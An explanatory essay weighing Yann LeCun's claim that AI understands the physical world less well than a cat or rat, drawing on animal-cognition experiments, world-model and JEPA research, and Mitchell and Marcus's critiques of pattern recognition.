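# Whether current AI systems can match animal-level cognition and act independently

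## What "animal-level" and "independent" mean

AI researchers disagree about whether today's systems understand the physical world as well as an ordinary animal does, and whether they can act without human support. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, wrote in a 2023 post that a house cat has far more common sense than any model of the kind behind ChatGPT (reprinted in Language Log's *LLM vs. a cat?*, 2024). In 2026 he told BBC News that even the most advanced systems understand the physical world less well than a laboratory rat, according to Daily Observer's *Beyond ChatGPT* (2026). Opponents answer that the models do understand, that robots are learning quickly, and that software agents already work for hours unaided.

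Mark Liberman, the linguist who wrote the Language Log post, had a smaller complaint, that "smart" covers many different abilities and no cat can summarise the news. This matters more than it seems to, because two people can agree on every fact about a robot and still disagree about whether it has reached the level of a cat, if one is thinking of how cats chase birds and the other of how cats do on tests. "Independent" leads to the same kind of disagreement.

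### The basic terms

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers, its parameters, which training adjusts. A *language model* is a neural network that developers train to predict the next piece of text, often giving it images as well, and then train further to answer, reason and use tools. A phone keyboard does a simple version of this prediction when it suggests "you" after someone types "thank". ChatGPT has had both kinds of training.

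A *world model* is an internal model that predicts what state the world will be in after a given action. It can be written as a function, *s′ = f(s, a)*, where *s* is the present state, *a* is a possible action and *s′* is the predicted next state. To plan, a person or machine runs *f* on several imagined actions, or chains of actions, and carries out the one whose predicted result is closest to the goal. A shopper plans this way when they take a tin from the top of a pyramid because they predict that pulling one from the bottom would topple it. LeCun uses the term in the same sense in Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), and his main criticism of language models is that they lack a world model.

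*Pattern recognition* means producing an output because the input resembles examples from training. A child who has memorized the times tables answers "seven times eight" this way, but has to work out "seventeen times eight". By "reasoning", critics of AI mean this second kind of performance, which works where no similar example exists.

*Object permanence* is knowing that an object still exists, and where it is, when it is out of sight. For example, a person who puts keys in a drawer knows they are still there after closing it.

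An *embodied agent* is a system that perceives and acts through a real or simulated body, such as a robot lawnmower or a computer-controlled video game character that finds its way by what it can see. A *vision-language-action model* is a robot controller, built on a language model, that turns camera images and an instruction such as "put the mug in the sink" into movements. *Teleoperation* is a person's remote control of a robot, either for the whole task or only when the robot gets stuck. If a delivery robot stops at a kerb until someone in an office steers it over, it is being teleoperated for those few seconds, and a video of the delivery may not show that a person stepped in.

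The usual measure for software agents is the *time horizon*, the length of task that an AI agent completes at a stated success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person needs. If an agent succeeds at half of the bookkeeping jobs that take an accountant one hour, its 50 per cent time horizon for bookkeeping is one hour, though the agent itself may take four minutes or all night.

*Animal-level cognition* means performing as well as a named species on a named set of abilities, such as finding hidden food or taking a detour. A robot that finds a ball behind the sofa as reliably as a dog does has reached dog level on that task. The definition is deliberately narrow, for reasons explained in the later discussion of animal experiments.

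### Three senses of independence

One kind of independence is *unassisted operation*, which means finishing a given task with no human help. Robot vacuum cleaners have been fully independent in this sense for years, within their narrow job. The owner presses a button, and the machine cleans the living room and drives back to its charger.

*Sustained operation* means continuing for a long time among events nobody planned for, and a robot vacuum does worse at this. When it runs unattended for three months, someone moves the sofa, a sock gets into the brush, the dog is sick on the carpet or the dust bin fills, and the robot stops and sends a message to a phone. Success at many separate tasks doesn't guarantee success at a long stretch of them, because small failures accumulate and the robot has to notice them and recover. If a robot gets through 99 per cent of its hours without trouble and the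 failures are independent, it will get through a 24-hour day without trouble only about 79 per cent of the time, and a week less than one time in five.

The last sense, *own goals*, means acting for ends that the system has for itself and that people did not set. The vacuum cleaner has no such goals. Its owner wants a clean floor, and its manufacturer wrote the routine that produces one. If the owner cancels the schedule for good, the machine stays in its dock however dirty the floor gets. So a machine can be fully independent in the sense of unassisted operation without having goals of its own. A pet cat has its own goals but needs assistance. It depends on people to feed it, open the door and take it to the vet, yet it hunts, sleeps and demands attention for reasons that no person gave it.

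The distinction matters for understanding much of the news about AI. A company that reports an agent working through the night is describing unassisted operation, or at most sustained operation. A philosopher who denies that the agent is autonomous usually means that it has no goals of its own, so both can be right.

### Why animals serve as the yardstick

Animals are a useful comparison because they can't talk. A system trained on most of the text on the internet can explain how to get round a fence without ever having encountered one, but the explanation is poor evidence that it could do so. A cat has to deal with the fence by perceiving, remembering and moving. Psychologists have also spent about a century designing tests for subjects that can't answer questions, with controls for smell, hints from the experimenter and habits that happen to succeed. Engineers can use these tests on AI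 systems because they require only behaviour.

The other reason to compare AI with animals is brain size. LeCun calculates that a cat has about 800 million neurons with roughly 2,000 connections (synapses) each, or 1.6 trillion connections, which is about the number of parameters in the largest language models. The press article that Language Log quotes adds an unconfirmed figure of some 1.8 trillion parameters for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, made up of eight models with 220 billion each. If the counts match and the cat still copes better with the physical world, then the models lack something other than size.

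Synapses and parameters are only loosely comparable. Liberman objects that a synapse, together with the cells it joins, is much more complicated than a parameter. If a synapse does more work than a parameter, the cat's brain is the larger system and its lead is unsurprising. Readers of his post pointed out that most of a cat's brain is used for seeing, hearing and moving the body. If so, the cat thinks with less of its brain, which makes its lead more puzzling. Nobody knows how many parameters a synapse is equivalent to, so we can't conclude much from the count.

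The underlying observation is older than language models, and its best-known form comes from the 1988 book *Mind Children* by Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. He wrote that it is comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills in perception and movement. This mismatch between what is hard for people and what is hard for machines is called *Moravec's paradox*.

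His explanation was evolutionary. He estimated that animals have been under selection for seeing, moving and staying alive for about a billion years, and the large sensory and motor regions of the brain hold the results. Abstract thought is perhaps less than a hundred thousand years old, and in Moravec's view people aren't yet very good at it. It seems difficult, and therefore impressive, only because we do it badly and have to concentrate. Seeing a cup and picking it up seems easy because very old and capable parts of the brain do the work without our noticing. This also makes the skill hard to program, because nobody can write down the steps by which they recognise a cup the way they can write down the steps of a proof.

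The contrast is still visible. In Digi.no's *Fem grunner til at det ikke finnes virkelig intelligente roboter* ("Five reasons why there are no truly intelligent robots", 2026), Kai Olav Ellefsen, a roboticist at the University of Oslo, says that chatbots solve hard exam questions and take on large programming jobs, while robots struggle with tasks that need no intelligence. He was impressed to see one empty a dishwasher. He also shares a half-joking definition from his field, that an intelligent robot is one that can make coffee in a hundred different homes. Doing so would require the robot to generalise, since no two kitchens are alike.

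Ellefsen, however, explains the gap without appealing to evolution. Language models had enormous quantities of text to learn from, and nothing comparable exists for movement. If the problem is a shortage of recordings, more recordings should fix it, whereas on Moravec's account the skill itself is complex, and a machine might need something like the structure that evolution built. Moravec was also writing about hand-written programs. Learned systems have since become good at recognising objects in photographs. Object recognition is as old as most of the abilities he had in mind, so evolutionary age can't fully explain which tasks are hard for machines.

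Some researchers proposed early on that AI should start by building artificial animals. The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested this in a short 1978 commentary called "Why Not the Whole Iguana?". AI programs of the time modelled small slices of human ability, such as chess, and Dennett thought this let designers leave out too much. He proposed modelling a complete creature, however simple, that has to do everything it needs to live. The creature could be imaginary, and his example was a three-wheeled Martian iguana. Rodney Brooks of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology took up a similar programme with actual robots. "Elephants Don't Play Chess", his 1990 paper, takes its title from an animal that is considered intelligent even though it can't play chess. It argued that intelligence should grow out of machines whose sensors and motors tie them to the real world, with simple behaviours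 in place before complicated ones.

### What rats do in mazes

People usually cite experiments by the American psychologist Edward Tolman as evidence that animals have a world model. *Tell me why*, a paper on episodic memory, summarises one he ran with Charles Honzik, in which three groups of hungry rats ran through a maze. The first group found food at the end from the first day and got steadily faster. The second never found any and improved little. The third found none for ten days, but after food appeared on the eleventh, they caught up with the first group and even ran faster. They must have been learning the layout during the ten days without food, although their speed didn't show it. Psychologists call this *latent learning*.

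Calling this learning "without reward" is a slight exaggeration, because getting out of the maze was itself a small reward. The effect otherwise seems fairly robust. According to *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations*, it appeared even in mazes with doors that stopped the rats from retracing their steps, though the way rats first encounter a maze strongly influences how well they learn later. Textbooks tend to omit these details. In *Behaviorism, Latent Learning, and Cognitive Maps*, Jensen (2006) reviewed 48 introductory psychology textbooks and found recurring errors about latent learning.

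Tolman's other famous result has held up much less well. In the "sunburst" experiment of 1946, he and two colleagues trained rats to reach food by a winding path, then blocked the path and offered 18 new ones fanning out from a central table. Of the 53 rats that made a choice, 19 (36 per cent) took the path that led almost straight to where the food had been, and the next most popular path drew 17 per cent. Tolman concluded that the rats had a mental map of the room and had used it to find a shortcut. Duvelle and Grieves (2026), in *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, collected the 47 experiments from all 13 published studies that used the design, including the original. Animals took the shortcut more often than chance in only 17 per cent of the experiments. More often they chose paths next to the one they had been trained on, or showed no preference.

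These results don't show that rats lack a mental map. Duvelle and Grieves claim only that the sunburst maze alone is a poor demonstration of one. Two of the later studies tested people, whose apparent shortcuts also came from steering by a visual landmark. People certainly can have mental maps, so failure in this maze can't show that a subject lacks one. The claim that AI falls short of a rat at navigation therefore needs a different test.

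### What cats do with hidden objects and strings

Tests of object permanence follow a scale of six stages that the psychologist Jean Piaget worked out for human infants. At first an infant doesn't search for a hidden object. By stage 3 it can retrieve one that is partly covered. At stage 4 it finds an object it saw being hidden, and at stage 5 one it saw move through several hiding places in turn. Researchers call both of these *visible displacement*. In stage 6, *invisible displacement*, the experimenter puts the object in a container, carries the container behind a screen, takes the object out there unseen, and then shows the infant the empty container. The infant has to work out that the object must be behind the screen. Children manage this between 18 and 24 months.

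*Feline Cognition and the Role of Nutrition* (McGrath, Horschler and Hancock, 2024), a review by three researchers at a pet-food company, reports that cats easily solve visible displacement tasks but fail invisible displacement tasks in most studies. Cats have passed a version of the invisible task that resembled hunting, which the review counts in their favour. Critics reply that those cats could have succeeded by learned association, without reasoning about where the object had gone.

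A recent study of cats in their own homes shows how hard such results are to interpret. Forman, Rowe and Leavens (2025), in *Object permanence in domestic cats (Felis catus) using violation-of-expectancy*, visited 18 cats in Brighton. In the simplest task, somebody put a favourite toy into one of two cardboard boxes while the cat watched. Cats found it in only 44 per cent of the trials, although earlier studies had repeatedly confirmed that they have this ability. In many of the failures, the cat hadn't moved towards either box. For invisible displacement, the team borrowed a method from research on babies, who look longer at events that seem impossible. The person hid both boxes behind a folder, either swapped them or only pretended to, and then brought the toy out of one, so that its location seemed either possible or impossible to the cat. Babies and dogs take more interest in the impossible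 outcome, but the cats were more likely to play with the toy after the possible one. They could evidently tell the two apart, but Forman and colleagues don't claim to know whether the preference comes from how cats think or from what they care about.

A test with strings produced a clearer failure. In 2009 Britta Osthaus, a psychology lecturer, and two graduate students tied treats to strings under a plastic screen, where 15 cats could see the food but could get it only by pulling the strings (Los Angeles Times, 2009). Every cat succeeded with a single string. With two parallel strings, only one of them baited, no cat consistently chose the right one. When the two strings crossed, one cat repeatedly chose the wrong string and the rest chose at random. Pulling a string to get food is therefore not evidence that a cat understands what the string does. Scientific American's *What's going on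 in your cat's head* reasonably suggests that cats may just love pulling string, with or without food attached. That would explain the wrong choices, but it would also make the successes with one string much weaker evidence of understanding.

*Dogs (Canis lupus familiaris) fail to show understanding of means-end connections* (Osthaus, Lea and Slater, 2005) reports that dogs do no better. But cats do seem to grasp some other kinds of physical cause and effect. The veterinary news site MRCVSonline describes another experiment, in which 30 cats watched someone shake a container that either rattled or made no sound and then turn it over, after which an object either fell out or didn't. Electromagnets let the experimenter produce a rattle with no object, or an object with no rattle. The cats paid more attention to the containers that rattled, as if expecting something to drop. The difference may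 simply be that cats hunt by ear but have no need to deal with crossed strings.

### What crows do with tools and strings

New Caledonian crows are the best-known tool users among birds. In the wild they trim twigs into hooks and cut strips from barbed pandanus leaves to pull grubs out of holes. In 2002 Alex Weir, Jackie Chappell and Alex Kacelnik at Oxford described a captive crow named Betty, who was given a straight wire and a small bucket of food at the bottom of an upright tube. She bent the wire into a hook and lifted the bucket out in nine of ten valid trials. In 2016 Christian Rutz and colleagues reported that crows caught in the wild bend plant stems when they make tools, so what had looked like invention may have been a habit of her species applied to a new material. Betty still had to apply it to wire, in the right place, which is more than most animals would do.

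Crows and parrots also do well with strings. They often pull up hanging food within seconds of first seeing the set-up, as *An Investigation into the Cognition Behind Spontaneous String Pulling* recounts, while tits and finches seem to need trial and error. Some researchers credit the quick birds with insight, meaning that they imagine the possible actions and choose one by its likely outcome. In AI terms, this is planning with a world model. A simpler explanation is that the bird tugs, sees the food come closer, and so tugs again. The two explanations lead to different predictions for when the bird can't see the food approach. In that case, crows new to strings fail to tell a broken string from a whole one, according to the summary in *Does bumblebee preference of continuous over interrupted strings in string-pulling tasks*. *Kea (Nestor notabilis) fail a loose-string connectivity task*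 reports that kea, New Zealand parrots with some of the best string-pulling records of any bird, failed a related test in which a string was loose.

The debate over animal cognition resembles the one over language models. An animal does something that looks like foresight, a sceptic suggests that association or feedback would produce the same behaviour, and researchers design a test for which the two explanations predict different results. Animals have failed many such tests. Critics who dismiss an AI system's success because pattern recognition might explain it should be ready to discount much animal success for the same reason.

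### A profile for each species

These tests don't rank species in a single order. *Horses Solve Visible but Not Invisible Displacement Tasks* (Trösch, Flamand and colleagues, 2020) found that horses, like cats, pass visible displacement tests but fail invisible ones. *Oriental pied hornbills (Anthracoceros albirostris) solve invisible displacement tasks* found that these large fruit-eating birds pass the invisible ones. A critical review cited by Forman and colleagues accepts compelling evidence for stage 6 only in great apes, but bird specialists dispute this. Dogs get round a V-shaped barrier to food faster than cats and improve with practice, which cats in the same study did not, but both species do badly on tests with strings. *In what sense are dogs special?* finds that some other carnivores and domestic animals have a sense of smell similar to the dog's, which makes the dog's less exceptional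 than its reputation.

A single species' scores also vary from task to task. McGrath and colleagues report that cats can keep a hidden object in working memory for at least a minute and can find food by following a person's pointing finger or gaze. But when the cats in the Brighton pilot study faced a transparent screen, they went straight up to it and sat down instead of walking around it.

"Animal-level" therefore refers to a profile of strengths and failures that differs between species and can't be reduced to a single score. A claim that AI is above or below a cat needs to name an ability and compare the two under similar conditions, including motivation, which is the easiest to forget. A robot attempts the task whenever someone switches it on. If one found the toy in 60 per cent of trials, it would score higher than the Brighton cats, but a good part of its lead would come from cats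 that never searched.

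## The argument that AI lacks an animal's model of the world

LeCun's remark about the rat was narrower than the version that spread. In the BBC interview reprinted in SigmaLive's *The future of AI*, he says that nobody has robots "nearly as good at understanding the physical world as a rat". Daily Observer's rewrite replaced the robots with the most advanced AI systems. In the same interview, he says he thinks language models will not lead to human-level or even animal-like intelligence, because they can't deal with real-world data.

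He made the same case throughout 2026, at Brown University in April, at the VivaTech fair in Paris in June and at the RAISE Summit there in July. It runs roughly as follows:

1. To act well in an unfamiliar situation, a system has to predict what its possible actions would do.
2. Language models learn to predict text, and almost none of the agents that companies build on them can predict the results of their own actions.
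3. Text contains too little about the physical world to supply this ability, and the method that works for text fails on video.
4. Animals do have the ability. Current AI therefore understands the physical world less well than a cat, and larger language models won't close the gap.

LeCun thinks language models have uses. French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* reports that at VivaTech he called them superhuman at translation and some programming. He says they succeed at programming and mathematics because reasoning in those fields consists largely of manipulating symbols, according to Gamble's *AI for the Real World*, an interview by an investor in LeCun's company.

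### Does acting well require prediction?

The claim is most convincing for new situations. A cat doesn't need to predict what will happen when it walks to a food bowl it has visited many times. Feedback can also replace prediction, as it may for birds that pull up food on a string. A software agent similarly uses feedback when it writes a program, runs it and reads the error message.

Learning by trial and error is fine where mistakes do little harm. LeCun told an audience at Davos in January that a car that learned to drive only this way would have to go off a cliff thousands of times, according to Stellar Moments' *Yann LeCun* (2026). Prediction matters most where an error would do serious harm or can't be undone, as is true in much of the physical world.

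It is less clear how far today's systems lack prediction. At Brown University, LeCun said that almost none of the agents have it, while he told Gamble that language models are completely incapable of it. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation with James Manyika of Google, he allows a partial exception for systems in which a language model writes many candidate answers and a second network picks the best, which he considers a very primitive form of search.

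Knowing that a network was trained on text also isn't enough to tell what it has learned. In Lex Fridman Podcast's 2024 *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, Fridman suggested that a system producing one word at a time might still draw on a rich internal model of the world. LeCun replied that this assumes such a model exists. That is fair, but his own argument assumes that it doesn't, and only experiments can show who is right. Adam Brown, a physicist at Google DeepMind who has debated LeCun, thinks that a simple training goal can produce complicated abilities, as natural selection did.

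LeCun's favourite demonstration has a similar weakness. He holds a pen upright on its tip and asks what will happen when he lets go. Even a toddler knows that it will fall, but nobody can know in which direction. A language model can give that same answer, because people have written many sentences like it, although SigmaLive says a model might commit to one outcome and almost certainly be wrong. The pen is a real difficulty for systems that have to predict the next frames of a video.

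LeCun points to what machines still can't do as evidence that something is missing. There are no general household robots, although a ten-year-old can clear the table and fill the dishwasher at the first attempt. There are also no Level 5 cars, which would drive themselves anywhere and in any conditions. He repeated the point in Seoul in October and added that any teenager learns to drive with a few hours of practice, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026) ("'AI godfather' Yann LeCun: the next generation of AI must understand the real world").

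These examples show a gap between machines and people, but none of them involves an animal, and a cat can't drive or fill a dishwasher either. LeCun credits cats with memory, an understanding of the physical world, some reasoning and the ability to plan complex actions. Cats' failures with crossed strings suggest that their planning has limits too. The lack of household robots doesn't show how AI compares with a cat on each of these abilities.

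### How much a four-year-old has seen

LeCun's best-known support for the claim about text is a comparison with what a child sees. He estimates that the largest language models are trained on about 10¹⁴ bytes of text (100 trillion, at roughly one letter per byte), which would take a person about 400,000 years to read. According to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, he told the RAISE Summit that a four-year-old has taken in about the same amount of data through vision alone.

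Gamble gives the figures behind this. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 11 hours a day. Each eye has roughly a million optic nerve fibres, and each fibre carries about one byte per second, so two eyes send about 2 megabytes per second to the brain:

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2,000,000 bytes ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes

A total of exactly 10¹⁴ bytes would need about 1.7 megabytes per second, which is close enough. The reading time is also about right for someone who reads 250 words a minute, eight hours a day.

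But LeCun's figures have changed. In the 2024 podcast, he said the optic nerve carries 20 megabytes per second, which gave the child ten times as much data as he now estimates. He also put the amount of text at a fifth of his current estimate. The Decoder's report on his debate with Brown combines the old rate with the new total, which are inconsistent.

| Where the figures appear | Visual data per second | Child's total as stated | Total that the rate implies over 16,000 hours | Text for training |
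|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lex Fridman Podcast | 20 megabytes | 10¹⁵ bytes | about 10¹⁵ bytes | 2 × 10¹³ bytes |
| The Decoder | 20 megabytes | 10¹⁴ bytes | about 10¹⁵ bytes | about the same as the child's stated total |
| Gamble | 2 megabytes | 10¹⁴ bytes | about 10¹⁴ bytes | about the same as the child's total |

Between 2024 and 2026, the child's lead in data over the language model shrank from about fifty times to nothing, but LeCun's conclusion stayed the same, so it can't have depended much on the quantity of data. If the totals are equal, his argument also requires that a byte of vision teach more about the physical world than a byte of text.

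The usual objection is that visual data is highly redundant, because one moment looks almost exactly like the next. A child who stares at a wall for a minute receives 120 million bytes by LeCun's estimate, enough to store more than a hundred novels, but learns almost nothing from them. Fridman similarly said in the podcast that language is already compressed and so holds more knowledge per byte.

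According to The Next Web, LeCun accepts that vision is redundant but says it carries a lot of information about how the world works. I think he is partly right, because a learner needs regularities and could predict nothing in a stream that never repeated. People also seldom write down what everyone can see, such as that a cup stays where you put it.

Even so, bytes are a poor measure of what a child has to learn from. Children who are blind from birth learn that dropped things fall, though they receive little or no data through the optic nerve. LeCun says sighted infants understand gravity by about ten months, and by then they have received perhaps a fifth of the four-year total. V-JEPA 2, a video model that LeCun's colleagues at Meta published in 2025, trained on more than a million hours of video, according to the abstract in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*. That is about sixty times as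 long as a four-year-old has been awake, yet nobody claims that the model knows the world as well as a four-year-old does. The child's advantage must come from something other than more video.

### What a kitten inherits

Part of an animal's model of the world may come from evolution. A kitten a few months old has had much less time to learn than a four-year-old child, yet it is already better at jumping onto a shelf. LeCun tells Manyika that human intelligence is specialised because it consists of what evolved to aid survival, but experience plays the main role in his account of learning. At Davos he mentioned octopuses, which never meet their parents and become highly intelligent within months. This could mean that they learn very efficiently or that they inherit a good deal.

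A mammal can't inherit a fully detailed world model. Its genome has around three billion letters, which would fit in less than a gigabyte, far too little to specify more than a trillion brain connections one by one. But the genome can build a brain that learns some things much more easily than others. A child's 10¹⁴ bytes of sensory data therefore reach a brain that natural selection has prepared to learn from them, while a language model starts training from random weights. Comparing the two only by the data they receive leaves out what evolution contributed to the child's brain.

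This weakens LeCun's data argument more than his conclusion. Even if part of a cat's world model comes from evolution, the cat still has that model, and engineers must find another way to give a machine one.

### Counting the cat's connections

The comparison between a cat's brain and GPT-4 uses even rougher numbers. LeCun's total of 1.6 trillion connections assumes a cat has 800 million neurons. Other reports of his talks give 280 million neurons, which would mean only 560 billion connections, about a third of GPT-4's reported size.

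Both neuron counts may be reasonable for different parts of the brain. In 2017 Débora Jardim-Messeder, Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues published a count of about 250 million neurons for the cat's cerebral cortex, the outer layer responsible for much of perception and planning. The 280 million figure is close to that. By their count, 800 million is much too high for the cortex, but it is less surprising for a larger part of the brain, because most of a mammal's neurons are outside the cortex, mainly in the cerebellum.

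The lower figure of 560 billion synapses would help LeCun, because the cat would then outperform the model with a third as many connections. But if one synapse is equivalent to ten parameters, the cat's brain is effectively about three times larger than the model, so Liberman's objection holds for the lower count too.

Small systems that plan are better evidence that the models lack something other than size. *LeWorldModel* (2026) describes a world model that plans actions in two- and three-dimensional control tasks with 15 million parameters, about a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's reported number. These tasks are much simpler than the ones a cat handles every day, but a model evidently doesn't need to be enormous to predict the results of actions.

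### Why predicting every pixel fails

Leading models also train on images, and often on audio and video, so LeCun can't base his argument on how little text conveys. In the 2024 podcast he called the image extensions of the time "hacks", because nobody had trained those systems to understand the world. More recently, he told Manyika that many researchers tried to "tokenize the world" by cutting pictures into small squares and treating each square like a word, and that this method doesn't work very well. He attributes this to how a language model handles uncertainty.

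A language model has a fixed dictionary of tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token, and the program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. After "the pen will fall to the", a model with 50,000 tokens might give "left" 40 per cent, "right" 40 per cent and "floor" most of the rest. The model can't predict the next word with certainty, but the 50,000 probabilities represent that uncertainty well.

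Video has no such dictionary. A small colour frame of 256 by 256 pixels contains 196,608 brightness values. If each can take 256 levels, the number of possible frames has more than 470,000 digits, so no network can list a probability for each one. LeCun says nobody knows how to usefully represent a distribution over such a space.

A simple alternative is to have the network produce one predicted frame and to penalise it for the squared difference between each predicted pixel and the real one. Suppose the pen falls to the left in half of the training videos and to the right in the other half. Take a pixel on the left, with the value 1 if the fallen pen covers it and 0 if not. If the network predicts *p*, its average penalty is

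½(1 − *p*)² + ½*p*²

which is smallest when *p* = ½. The same is true on the right. The best possible prediction is therefore a frame with a half-transparent pen on both sides, something that never happens. This is the blurry average LeCun complains about. More training can't remove it, because by this measure the network has already found the best answer.

Irrelevant detail makes the problem worse. When a camera pans across a room, a system might predict that a wall and a lamp will come into view, but it can't know what painting hangs on the wall or what the carpet looks like. The carpet covers far more pixels than the pen, so it counts for more in the penalty. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) also describes how predicting pixels makes a model use capacity on texture and lighting that may not matter for reasoning or action.

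LeCun says that he and his colleagues spent about ten years on methods of this kind and failed. That alone proves little, since someone else might have succeeded, but he also compares two ways of training the same kind of network. A network trained to reconstruct damaged images learned worse features for recognising objects than one trained on labelled images. The network's design was evidently good enough, so the problem was the reconstruction task.

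Newer video generators avoid the blur. Many are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step to produce one sharp possible future instead of an average of all possible futures. LeCun responded at Davos that their output looks good but doesn't capture how things really move. He replied "absolutely no way in hell" when Marc Pollefeys, a computer vision researcher at ETH Zurich, objected that predicting pixels can work for narrow handling tasks with a known starting position.

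That reply seems too strong. SigmaLive mentions Dreamer, a Google world model that learned to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft by predicting what would happen next. It makes these predictions in a compressed form, as LeCun recommends, but it learns that form partly by reconstructing images, which he says doesn't work. Dreamer shows that a system can plan even if it learns partly by reconstruction, though it doesn't refute him about natural video, because a game made of blocks is easier to predict than a kitchen.

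### How JEPA predicts a summary

LeCun's alternative, which he introduced in 2022, is the *joint embedding predictive architecture*, or JEPA. An embedding is a list of numbers that a network computes from an image or video clip and that serves as a summary of it. A JEPA predicts the summary and never tries to draw the picture. In slightly simplified notation, training works like this:

1. Take a video clip *y* and make an incomplete version of it, *x*, for example by covering parts of the picture.
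2. A network called the encoder turns both into summaries, *f(x)* and *f(y)*.
3. A second network, the predictor, estimates the summary of the full clip from the summary of the incomplete one. Its estimate is *g(f(x), c)*, where *c* is any extra information, such as an action.
4. Training adjusts the networks to make the distance between the estimate *g(f(x), c)* and the real summary *f(y)* as small as possible.

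The encoder and the predictor learn together, so the system can learn which details to ignore without being told. If the encoder's summary included the direction of the pen's fall, the predictor would often be wrong and the penalty would stay high. Training therefore pushes the encoder to leave out the direction and keep the fact that the pen ends up lying flat, which is easy to predict. LeCun compares this to the gas law, which predicts the pressure of a gas from its temperature and volume without tracking individual molecules.

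The same incentive can lead an encoder to give every clip the same summary, such as a row of zeros. The summaries are then perfectly predictable but carry no information about the clips. Researchers call this *collapse*, and *LeWorldModel* describes preventing it as one of the central challenges in training a JEPA. Training therefore also needs a way to keep the summaries informative. One method, contrastive learning, pushes apart the summaries of inputs that don't belong together.

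To plan, the system needs a predictor that acts as a world model, using summaries instead of full states. A user supplies a picture of the goal, the encoder summarises it, and the program searches for the actions whose predicted result is closest to that summary. The V-JEPA 2 team added less than 62 hours of robot video to the million hours of internet video, and robot arms in two laboratories then picked up and placed objects without any training data from those laboratories.

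LeCun uses "reasoning" to mean this search through imagined actions. He considers the written-out reasoning of chatbots a very inefficient substitute.

### Problems that JEPA leaves unsolved

Predicting summaries has some theoretical support. In *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) connect the error a JEPA makes in training with how far its plans fall short of the best ones. They find that a larger summary can represent more but is harder to learn from limited data. In their experiments, predicting summaries was more robust when observations were unpredictable and planning was difficult, which is where LeCun says it should help.

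But unpredictable details can matter. If a full cup of coffee stands to the left of the pen, a system that has dropped the direction of the fall from its summary can't warn that the cup might tip over. To do that, it would need to represent both possibilities and how likely each one is. *VJEPA* (2026), which proposes a probabilistic version of JEPA and is distinct from the similarly named V-JEPA 2, notes that existing JEPA world models are deterministic, meaning that they predict a single summary and don't represent uncertainty about the future. LeCun agrees that future systems should be able to predict how reliable their predictions are.

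Another difficulty is the shortage of suitable data. A world model needs to learn which action caused which change, and ordinary video doesn't record actions. *From Tokens to States* (2026) estimates that there are about a billion samples that pair observations with actions, against some ten trillion tokens of text, and argues that people who attribute the gap purely to architecture underrate this shortage. If so, some of the failings LeCun blames on language models come from a lack of action data that will also affect his own systems. The result with 62 hours of robot video suggests that a system can learn a lot from a little action data after training on enough ordinary video, though picking up and placing objects is a modest test.

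Long plans are harder still. Someone travelling from New York to Paris decides to go to the airport, then to take a taxi there, then to walk to the lift, without planning each muscle movement. LeCun thinks a machine would need several world models to plan this way, with detailed ones for the next second and coarser ones for the next hour. He calls this kind of planning a completely unsolved problem. A JEPA that moves one object to match a picture falls far short of the planning he credits to animals.

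### LeCun's stake in AMI Labs

LeCun has a financial interest in being right. He is executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs (AMI Labs), a Paris company that builds world models on the JEPA approach. He tells audiences that language models are a dead end, and the company is worth more if investors believe this. Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding* reports that the company raised $1.03 billion in its first round, at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money. The investors include Nvidia, Samsung and Jeff Bezos's investment firm.

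But he held the view long before he had the company. He posted about the house cat in 2023, and IEEE Spectrum's *AI and psychology researchers debate the future of deep learning* covers an older debate in which he said he would be happy to end his career with a machine as smart as a cat or a rat. He left Meta partly because it had turned to catching up with its rivals on language models. His stake in the company is a better reason to be careful with his forecasts for JEPA than to dismiss his criticism of other systems. Many of his opponents also have a stake, since they work for companies that sell language models.

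AMI Labs has yet to show that its approach works outside research. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, says it is starting with fundamental research and won't have a product within months. He predicted that every company would soon call itself a world-model company to raise money. LeCun told the BBC that AMI Labs would spend the rest of 2026 refining its model and hoped it would be in use in 2027, at first in industry. At Brown he said researchers might be convinced within five years, at the very best, that they were on a good path towards human-level intelligence.

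## The argument that recognising patterns is not thinking

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute in New Mexico, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, argue that a language model can reach a right answer by recognising patterns, without any reasoning. Experimenters test for this by changing how a problem looks while keeping its logic the same. The change should hardly affect someone who understands the problem, but a solver that relies on resemblance to familiar problems should begin to fail.

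### Right answers for the wrong reason

In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Mitchell describes a student who has memorised a textbook problem and its solution without learning the principle behind them. The student cannot solve a slightly different version of the problem. Psychologists call this performance without competence. The opposite happens when a student who knows the material freezes in the exam.

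Her other example is Clever Hans, a horse in Germany in the early 1900s who answered sums by tapping his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans failed when he couldn't see the questioner or when the questioner didn't know the answer. The horse was reading people's faces, which changed slightly when he reached the right number. Mitchell describes a similar case, an AI system that did well on questions about diagrams in scientific papers but could also answer them without the diagrams, because the wording of the questions revealed the answers.

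Marcus has made a related argument since before language models existed. In his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*, he discussed a small neural network trained to copy binary numbers using only even examples, which all end in 0. Given the odd number 1111, it produced 1110. People who see the same examples grasp the rule "repeat the number" and apply it to any number. Marcus concluded that networks of this kind learn the regularities in their examples but don't acquire rules with variables, like those in algebra. Today's models are vastly larger and have a different design, so the old result doesn't settle whether they share this limitation, but Marcus makes much the same criticism of them.

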